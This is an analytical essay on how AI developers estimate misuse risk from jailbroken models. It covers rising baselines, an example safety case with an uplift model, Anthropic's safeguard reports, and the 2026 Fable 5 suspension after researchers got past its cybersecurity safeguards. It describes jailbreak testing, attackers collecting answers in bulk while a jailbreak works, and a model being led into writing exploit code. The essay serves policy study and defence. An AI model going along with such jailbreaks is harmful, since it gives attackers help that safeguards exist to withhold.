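Suppose the baseline rises from 1% to 2.5%, perhaps because other companies have released models that are easy to misuse, and nothing else changes. The developer's model now adds 200 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.1 successes a year, down from 0.4. The developer can truthfully report that its marginal risk has fallen by 75%, although total successes have more than doubled, from 2.4 to 5.1 a year.

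The marginal-uplift case can hold for every developer at once even when their models cause all the added harm. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with no working safeguards, and either model alone would raise the success rate from 1% to 3% across 200 attempts a year. Each model adds nothing given that the other exists, but together they add four successes a year.

Good safeguards reduce this problem, but how much depends on whether the same jailbreaks work on both models. If each model blocks 90% of attackers and the models' weaknesses are unrelated, 19% of attackers can jailbreak at least one. The pair then adds 0.76 successes, and 0.36 would not have happened without each company's model, so the two marginal figures sum to 0.72, close to the total. If one technique works on both models, the pair adds 0.4 successes and each company's marginal figure is again zero. This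 is another reason to let researchers warn every affected developer about a jailbreak.

A developer can reply that withholding its model would not lower the baseline. In the example, successes would fall only from 5.1 to 5.0, and legitimate users would lose the model. This is correct for a single release, and a critic who wants the model withheld has to say what would be gained. But the reply treats other companies' releases as fixed, and every company can make the same argument. It also overlooks that a model attackers can jailbreak today becomes part of the baseline for its successor.

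The Frontier Model Forum says that the acceptability of a model's residual risk depends partly on "the broader risk landscape", which allows for a rising baseline. A developer that lets its baseline rise can meet the same standard with weaker safeguards as its rivals' models spread. If the developer froze the baseline at 1%, it would keep reporting 0.4 whatever its rivals released.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses both kinds of baseline. A footnote limits "harm" to harm beyond what attackers could do with 2023 tools. But under the company policy that the report was meant to satisfy, the test is whether a jailbroken model greatly increases attackers' abilities "relative to other available tools", which improve every year. The difference between the two baselines was small in May 2025, and it matters more with each new generation of models.

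Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separates the two questions. "Marginal" risk is what the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. This is an improvement because rivals' carelessness alone can't lower the absolute figure. Even an industry full of careful companies could add a lot of risk. With the invented numbers, if ten developers had unrelated weaknesses and safeguards that each stopped 90% of attackers, 65% of attackers would get into at least one model, adding 2.6 successes a year.

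Anthropic's absolute figure describes a hypothetical industry, though. FAR.AI found that two of four leading models were cheap to jailbreak in most domains, so the actual total risk depends heavily on the weakest capable model. No single developer is responsible for estimating that total.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate these terms and defend the result. The paper was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. Its hypothetical developer has a model that would give attackers real help without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to matter. The developer has to show that the model with safeguards adds no more expected harm than a threshold, T. The attackers are novices with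 less than $30,000, and an attempt is defined as at least two weeks' work.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that represents the steps of an attack, and red-teamers try to get the guarded model to answer each one. A grader scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model. The results give a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours. Several choices in the paper's method work against the developer's interest. Red-teamers can attack the requests in any order, which a real attacker can't, and they learn whether each answer was good enough. They can buy jailbreaks on black markets, and they hold no shares in the company.

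When the developer would have banned a red-teamer's account, it tells them so and adds hours to their total, because an actual ban would waste their time. A second team works out how many hours to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. The example developer also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has discovered. In the test, it retrains them after every three fulfilled requests if that comes sooner, because the paper assumes that a novice could not use more than three answers a day.

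The developer then converts hours into risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

added risk = attempts × damage per success × (average success chance with the guarded model − average success chance with no model)

The averages run over how long attackers persist. Experts estimate the success curve for attackers without AI, and they use capability tests to draw a second curve for attackers with the unguarded model. The red-team results then delay the second curve:

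success chance at time (r ÷ Q + E(r)) with safeguards = success chance at time (r ÷ Q) without them

Here r is the number of requests an attacker has had answered, Q is the number they make per day, and E(r) is the total time they have spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day, so they would need 20 days with an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards.

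The estimate then depends on how many attackers would persist for 80 days. Suppose all 200 attackers in the first example would persist for 20 days but only 20 of them for 80, and the model's help counts only once an attacker has all 60 answers. The result is again 0.4 added successes. The safeguards in this model work by making attackers give up. The red team can measure the 60 days, but how long attackers would persist is an expert's guess, and the estimate depends on it just as much.

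Sometimes a developer wouldn't need these numbers. If getting past the safeguards plainly takes more time than the answers save, experts can conclude that attackers gain nothing. The equations are for less obvious cases.

They have a flaw that favours the developer. An attacker who wastes months on jailbreaks can end up with a lower success chance than one who never opened the model, so the calculated uplift can be negative. A real attacker would be likely to give up on the model and go back to the internet. The developer can avoid this by never letting the guarded curve fall below the no-model curve. (The paper's printed equation for risk with no model also contains the unguarded model's curve, presumably a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

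Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but say that the developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. Each assumption could also make the estimate too low.

| Assumption | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Attackers succeed only after at least two weeks of work | Fast attacks, including many cyberattacks |
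| The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year | People who try only because the model exists |
| Attempts are independent | One success that teaches or inspires others |
| The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Help that makes an attack more destructive |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as with an unguarded model | Attackers who switch to requests that the safeguards allow |
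| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | Attackers who collect answers in bulk while a jailbreak works |

The estimate can depend heavily on the second assumption, that the model's release doesn't change the number of attempts. If the release increased attempts by 10%, from 200 to 220, the first example would have 2.2 successes at the baseline rate and another 0.44 from the model's help. That total is 0.64 more than the two successes that would have happened without the release, compared with 0.4 more if attempts stayed fixed. A red team could not detect the increase in attempts, because it tests only the safeguards.

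The red-team term is firmer, but it needs testers who are better than the attackers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a failure to misuse a model is reassuring only if the evaluators can find and exploit every route that malicious people could. Paid specialists probably do outperform a novice with under $30,000. Their results don't show what a well-funded expert team could do, a threat that the example leaves out and that Anthropic now worries about with Mythos 5. The specialists may also do worse than everyone else on the internet combined, whose posts novices can copy.

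### Simulating a leak

Clymer and colleagues deal with that last problem by assuming the safeguards will fail. They simulate many deployments in which attempts begin at random times, and at a chosen moment someone releases a universal jailbreak that leaves the model as useful as if it had no safeguards. Attackers partway through an attempt then progress at the faster rate. The rate of successful attacks climbs and then levels off.

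With the paper's example settings, risk passes the threshold T three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer promises to fix any such problem within one month, by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access to the model. The developer can therefore argue that risk stays below T even in the worst case.

The developer promises not to release a model whose estimated risk exceeds T, to keep the red team working after release, and to act before the estimate reaches T. The ongoing search matters more to the safety case than the test before release, because the search has to find the jailbreak early enough for the month to be enough time to act.

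The three-month delay depends on settings that Clymer and colleagues chose as an illustration, and they call the one-month response time arbitrary too. A higher threshold would lengthen the delay, and faster attackers would shorten it. The simulation also assumes that a released jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. Its reliance on the sixth assumption, about bulk requests, may be the more serious problem. An attacker who hears that a jailbreak works and expects a patch has a strong reason to collect months' worth of answers in a weekend, and the patch wouldn't take those answers back. Clymer and colleagues write that one month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak could let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

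Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say that the approach suits threats that need many requests over days or weeks. If there are many different ways to cause the harm, a set of test requests may not represent them all. They also warn that overly cautious estimates would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They still think an uncertain model is better than none. That seems right for comparing safeguards or deciding how quickly to patch, which depend on ratios and delays, but it is much less clear for the final claim that risk is below T, which depends on every uncertain term.

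The example leaves out measures that make society more resilient, such as using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. In the formula, these lower either the damage per success or the success rates both with and without the model. They are the main way to address the rising baseline, because they reduce the harm that remains even if a developer withholds its model.

### The institute's five steps

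The example follows a procedure that the AI Security Institute had published a few months earlier in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that the safeguards work, and plan regular reassessments. Developers then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to help gather or review the evidence, and it sees value in publishing the justification, with redactions if needed.

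A developer could complete all five steps without estimating risk, by writing that its safeguards must prevent malicious cyberattacks and then judging that they do. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced the example safety case, notes that developers need to know what level of a measured quantity, such as hours of red-team effort, corresponds to an acceptable risk. The uplift model is one way to find that level, which depends on how patient attackers are, since a 50-hour threshold that is ample against impatient attackers might not deter patient ones.

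### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced a real version of the example in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards against biological weapons. Its policy required the model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. The company said it could not quantify this requirement because it had no solid real-world statistics on weapons attacks with AI. Instead, it set out to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone get such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way.

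Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focused on universal jailbreaks that preserve most of the model's ability, especially those that anyone could find with a web search. These jailbreaks were widely available for most AI models at the time. Anthropic predicted that they would generally be available for its newly protected models "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

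This prediction is the closest thing to a jailbreak chance in the report, and it is a judgement. Over 90 days, one day in ten is nine days and one day in five is 18. At three useful answers a day, the novice's limit in the example safety case, that makes 27 to 54 answers, roughly the dozens that Anthropic thought a novice would need. A patient attacker could wait for the open days, and one who collected answers in bulk would need fewer open days. But Anthropic presented the prediction as an upper estimate and expected most jailbreaks to weaken the model's answers.

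In the February 2025 public demo, the four people who got all eight answers spent at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Someone with seven answers still needed at least three more hours for the last one, so the techniques didn't transfer effortlessly from question to question. To test how quickly it could recover, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could take days. But the new classifier also blocked 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

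Not all of this applied to the deployed system. Anthropic noted that demo participants had attacked earlier classifiers, while the deployed ones were smaller and had a lower target for false refusals. It relied on automated tests to compare the two. The deployed version blocked 98.3% of attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. This is evidence that the deployed system was no weaker against old attacks, but it doesn't show the same for new ones.

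The report also describes an uplift trial that, unlike others, included a group using a jailbroken guarded model. Anthropic asked 24 people with science or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's working jailbreak. The unguarded group did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, despite getting an extra day to make up for technical problems.

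This result directly supports the uplift claim, because the safeguards failed and the attackers still gained nothing measurable. With eight people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It covered one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would help attackers as little. That caution was justified, since Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic later found that the strongest jailbreaks barely reduce newer models' abilities. The companion report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), said that jailbreaks that greatly reduce a model's abilities are unlikely to help attackers. That is probably true, but the argument then depends on attackers not finding jailbreaks that leave those abilities largely intact.

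Anthropic assessed the less likely routes by reasoning, without measurement. It judged that an attacker was unlikely to find a universal jailbreak privately, buy one, exploit a customer whose account has no classifiers, or steal the model. It admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little help or who pursue weapons it hadn't planned for, and argued that its policy didn't require strong assurance in those cases.

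### The 2026 update

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which replaced the safeguards report and covers all the company's models, gives the first public check on the earlier forecast. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for its protected models since May 2025, a better result than the forecast of one day in five to ten. Its bounty program had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic also paid firms to search private forums. They found nothing, but Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether there were no jailbreaks or the firms hadn't reached the right places.

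The 2025 argument also relied on quick repair and on several ways of noticing a problem, and both had weakened. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its testers found privately, and it was still fixing the most recent one. It didn't say how long the fixes took, so outsiders can't compare them with the one-month limit in the example safety case. It had also put less emphasis on searching its logs for jailbreaks in use, because the results were not actionable enough.

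A risk estimate based only on jailbreaks would leave out misuse by users who are exempt from the classifiers and so don't need a jailbreak. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 accounts without the classifiers, and a few hundred other people had exemptions, in addition to government staff with security clearances. Anthropic now called misuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible" and expected to grant more exemptions.

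Anthropic's uplift evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was the planning-trial result for Claude Opus 4, because it had not repeated the trial. Anthropic saves these expensive trials for weaker models, to decide whether they need the stronger safeguards. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it leaves Anthropic without a direct measurement of uplift from the model that matters most to the risk estimate.

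Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible", and it gave the marginal and absolute risk the same label. In the invented example, the marginal risk could be 0.1 and the absolute risk 2.6, a difference that a verbal label may be too coarse to show.

### Measured terms and judged terms

The table compares the example safety case with Anthropic's two arguments, term by term.

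| Term | Example safety case | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert estimate | No figure | No figure |
| Chance of a working jailbreak | Red-team hours measured; attackers' patience estimated | Red-team hours measured on earlier classifiers; public availability forecast | Bounty and searches on the live system; no figure for attackers |
| Success with the model | Expert estimate, using capability tests | Scores for written plans, including one trial with a jailbreak | Scores for written plans with an older model |
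| Success at the baseline | Expert estimate | Scores for plans written with only the internet | The same control score |
| Damage per success | Expert estimate | No figure | Costs of past pandemics as a guide |
| Threshold | A number, T | Significant obstacles to the likeliest routes | A strong argument that users do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |

Anthropic has some measurements for the three middle terms, but it can't put them directly into the formula, because scores for written plans are not success rates. If the 38-point gap in the Opus 4 trial were a difference in success rates, 200 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of a jailbreak, would lead to an implausible 7.6 additional successes a year. Converting a score into a chance of success would require knowing how often people with such plans succeed, and there are almost no real cases to learn from.

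Other developers have published less. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of companies' safety claims, found Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence on biological misuse decent but short of a full, valid safety case. It found almost no information in Google DeepMind's report. Without results from OpenAI's bounties, outsiders can't estimate even the jailbreak term for its models.

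## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Developers usually decide for themselves whether the marginal-uplift case justifies releasing a model, but in June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic. After a reported jailbreak, it ordered the company to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic had to defend the marginal-uplift argument to officials who were free to ignore it. The government lifted the order after 18 days, by which time Anthropic had also trained a new classifier and promised officials early access to future models.

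### Release and withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. Axios instead says that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called. The Washington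 Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relays a Wall Street Journal account that Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that the officials decided to cut off access, and that President Trump approved the decision soon after. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and Amazon says it doesn't disclose details of such discussions with governments.

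Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

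The restriction also covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it cut off everyone, and the public lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

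### What Anthropic compared

That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

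Anthropic gave a fuller comparison on 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested produced the same demonstration. It named eight: five of its own, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, plus GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

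Anthropic ran these tests itself, and most of the models it named for the exploit were its own products, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them because the three outside models did as well. Kimi K2.7 is the most useful comparison, since anyone can download it and no American order could withdraw it. If the tests were sound, the particular answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing new.

It is hard to tell how sound the comparisons with weaker models were, because Anthropic reported that those models "could" find the flaws but didn't say how many attempts they made or how much guidance they received. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries and one that finds it every time would both fit that description. A tester who already knows the flaw can also make the task easier by pointing a weak model to the right code, whereas an attacker has to search for it.

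The tasks were also easy enough for the smallest model to complete, so they couldn't distinguish between models or show what the same technique would have drawn out of Fable 5 on harder code. Anthropic could have tested this by using Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. If Fable 5 still missed them, that would have been strong evidence that its safeguards protected the expert-level abilities. Anthropic stated that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it reported results only for the flaws in Amazon's report.

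Anthropic's comparison also covered only one report. According to CNAS, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had received a report of only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies found different techniques, the comparison did not cover them. Anthropic said that every jailbreak reported by the end of June was minor, but it gave evidence only for Amazon's.

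Anthropic's defence is weakest on the exploit demonstration. The company called everything in Amazon's report routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked only because of their wide safety margin. But the detailed list of blocked uses that Anthropic published in July classes exploit development as high-risk and says the company blocks the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. By that list, it appears the safeguards should have blocked the demonstration even without the safety margin. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, describes the output as scripts for testing whether a repair works, which would make it defensive work. The same code can be used to test a repair or to attack a system, so the disagreement may be only about what to call it.

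### The government's reasons

The government said little in public about why it acted. Lutnick's letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The Commerce Department had cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner".

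Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave the fullest explanation on the record in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked him about Jassy's intervention, he replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Kessler also said other departments had not reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to.

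Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had just been negotiating with the agency, but if its account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. These judgments don't necessarily conflict, because CAISI may have reached its view after the order, or it may have thought the safeguards were strong but not strong enough for a model that dangerous.

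Unnamed officials gave Axios reasons closer to the second explanation. One said the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

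An official who thinks this way won't find the model comparison very reassuring. Anthropic had shown that the first leak was harmless, but the official was worried about the next one. Fortune notes that Anthropic had repeatedly said models of this class had superhuman hacking skills and were too dangerous for general release, which probably added to the worry. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those skills, and outsiders had found a gap in them within two days.

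However, testers find narrow jailbreaks in every model, so finding one quickly in Fable 5 is weak evidence that a universal one exists. Anthropic's own documentation gave a better reason for concern. CNAS reports, citing the Fable 5 model card, that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both may be true, depending on the definition of "universal", but a specialist team was making quick progress. The same institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours that April, which strengthens Anthropic's claim that attackers already had alternatives.

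The order was badly suited to stopping a jailbreak. It restricted people by nationality, so on paper it barred a Canadian hospital from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. It also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners had and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. These terms make more sense if officials were worried about foreign powers obtaining the underlying model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but does not indicate the evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company. If that suspicion was behind the order, the argument about uplift from Amazon's jailbreak was irrelevant.

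Outsiders can't settle the question because the two most important pieces of evidence, the model comparison and the risk evaluation, remained private, and each side released only its own conclusion. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Moussouris but did not publish it. The government did not publish the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, and nobody has explained what the other five companies told officials.

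### Outside experts

Moussouris founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly documented flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code, but the researchers then got help from it that she considers ordinary defensive work. She calls the order misguided and says nobody could remove the model's ability to give such help without making it worse at repairing software.

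Her account is the closest thing to an independent check on Anthropic's description. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, but she is an established expert who put her name to a detailed judgement, and she disagreed with Anthropic about the remedy. She also describes planted flaws, whereas Anthropic's first statement mentioned only previously known vulnerabilities. Finding planted flaws is better evidence of a model's skill than finding documented ones, which may have appeared in its training data. But it doesn't show that a model can find the hard, unknown flaws that worry governments.

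A group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director asking them to lift the order. More than 100 people in cybersecurity signed the letter, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and that the ability in question was available from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi. They also said that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

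Moussouris also signed the letter, but she said the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their support can't confirm Anthropic's tests. They drew on daily experience with these tools, which is good evidence about what weaker models can do in general. They also had a professional interest in keeping the best tools available.

The letter's signatories made a somewhat different argument from Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that Fable 5's safeguards had still blocked the exceptional abilities, so the jailbreak had exposed only unexceptional ones. The signatories argued that Mythos had no exceptional abilities to block. Anthropic could hardly agree, because it was still advertising Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The signatories' argument implied that Fable 5's strict safeguards were largely unnecessary, while Anthropic's implied that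 the government had grounds to worry about what a better jailbreak might release.

Members of Congress mostly objected to the procedure. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restricting exports of frontier models may sometimes be justified, but that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had driven this one.

### What ended the suspension

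Lutnick eased the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had reportedly taken over the negotiations from chief executive Dario Amodei. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter also mentioned, without elaborating, a review of "diversion risks" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

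The model with fewer safeguards came back first, to a list of named organisations. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, and has little to do with how much one jailbreak leaked.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved organisations. In a post on X that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic published a longer list, which included giving government testers early access to its most capable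 models and their safeguards, promptly reporting significant jailbreaks, and providing computing power for government research.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it said, the model might give information too sparse to help an attacker. Developers can usually block a known technique, and the figure doesn't show how the classifier would do against someone who varied the approach. Anthropic didn't say how many trials the figure was based on. It admitted that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

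The fix also fits poorly with Anthropic's defence. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If the comparison was right, an attacker who used Amazon's technique after 1 July could get equivalent help from Opus 4.8. The classifier would have reduced risk only if the comparison was wrong or if the technique could be used to get more dangerous help. Anthropic may have wanted to show that it could close a reported gap quickly, after the source quoted by Axios accused it of failing to do so.

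There is little sign that the uplift argument persuaded the government. Anthropic had made it in outline on the day of the order, and the order stayed in place. Lutnick's published remarks mention safeguards, commitments and approval, but not what weaker models can do. Kessler was still defending the original evaluation in July. On the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. GPT-5.6 was only just launching, so the request can't have been based on what had leaked from it in public use, and officials were evidently restricting models by how capable they were.

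The argument may have had more influence in private. Officials spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Anthropic, and someone at CAISI may have concluded that the bypass was trivial. But the government also faced other pressures. Customers had lost a product they relied on, a litigant had sued on 23 June, Representative Sam Liccardo's office had published a letter questioning the order, and critics were warning that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Any of these could have swayed officials who still thought the jailbreak was serious. The people who clearly accepted the argument were security professionals, many of whom already thought that weaker models could do this work.

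In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects to the terms of Fable 5's return. She argues that the new classifier sends ordinary debugging to a weaker model, that most organisations needing help will never qualify for Mythos 5, and that attackers can use open-weight or foreign models. She also expects other American developers to tighten their safeguards to avoid being singled out. Her two main claims are in tension, because if other models find the same bugs, defenders lose little without Fable 5's help on those bugs. The main harm comes from the classifier mistakenly blocking harmless coding requests, where Fable 5 may be much better than the weaker model.

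That drawback was partly temporary, because Anthropic's September policy for Fable 5.1 permitted much of what the June classifier was built to block.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, whose report had started the affair. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

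| Axis | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Existing tools do as much | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
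| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if it helps people who are already good at hacking, and high on ease of weaponization if people who are bad at prompting can still make it work.

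Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means three, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Each additional point stands for another multiplication, so adding scores is roughly the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. A zero anywhere in a multiplication makes the result zero, but the draft applies that rule only to capability gain. If a jailbreak scores zero there, assessors stop and record CJS-0. A jailbreak that scores zero for breadth can still earn a high total on the other axes.

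The total sets a minimum for the final level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough on its own, because there is no quick fix, or because the jailbreak combines with other open problems. This stops a developer from arguing a bad score down afterwards, but the developer can still choose a generous baseline at the start, which lowers capability gain and therefore the minimum.

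In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak falls from a serious rating in December 2021 to CJS-0 today because the baseline has risen. The lower rating correctly measures what an attacker gains today, but ratings go out of date. A jailbreak that a developer leaves unfixed will tend to fall down the scale as other models improve, which is an example of the rising-baseline problem.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would score CJS-0, since existing models could already do what it enabled. The scale would have given the government a clear answer in June only if officials had accepted that comparison, which they had no independent reason to trust. The measured capability gain also depends on which outputs the assessors examine. The technique scores zero on Amazon's easy examples but might have scored higher on what it could extract from harder code, and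 the draft doesn't tell assessors how far to look beyond the examples in a report.

### Criticisms and later versions

CNAS had proposed a different set of axes on 26 June, before Anthropic published the details of its own. Its universality axis resembles Anthropic's breadth, and its diffusion axis combines discoverability with ease of use. Unlocks covers how dangerous the content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the Anthropic draft, records whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task in which the model acts on its own. This axis would have shown the UK institute's progress from single exchanges to longer tasks, which the CJS scale would capture only indirectly.

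CNAS also wanted someone other than the developer to score jailbreaks. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack and test it on models from across the industry. Anthropic ran the same comparison in June, but it had a product to defend. Officials would then choose a response to match the severity, from a patch to identity checks to a full shutdown. Anthropic committed to a specific response only for the most severe class of jailbreak, promising to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed one. With a severity scale alone, a government can judge how bad a jailbreak is but not when to intervene, which was the question in June.

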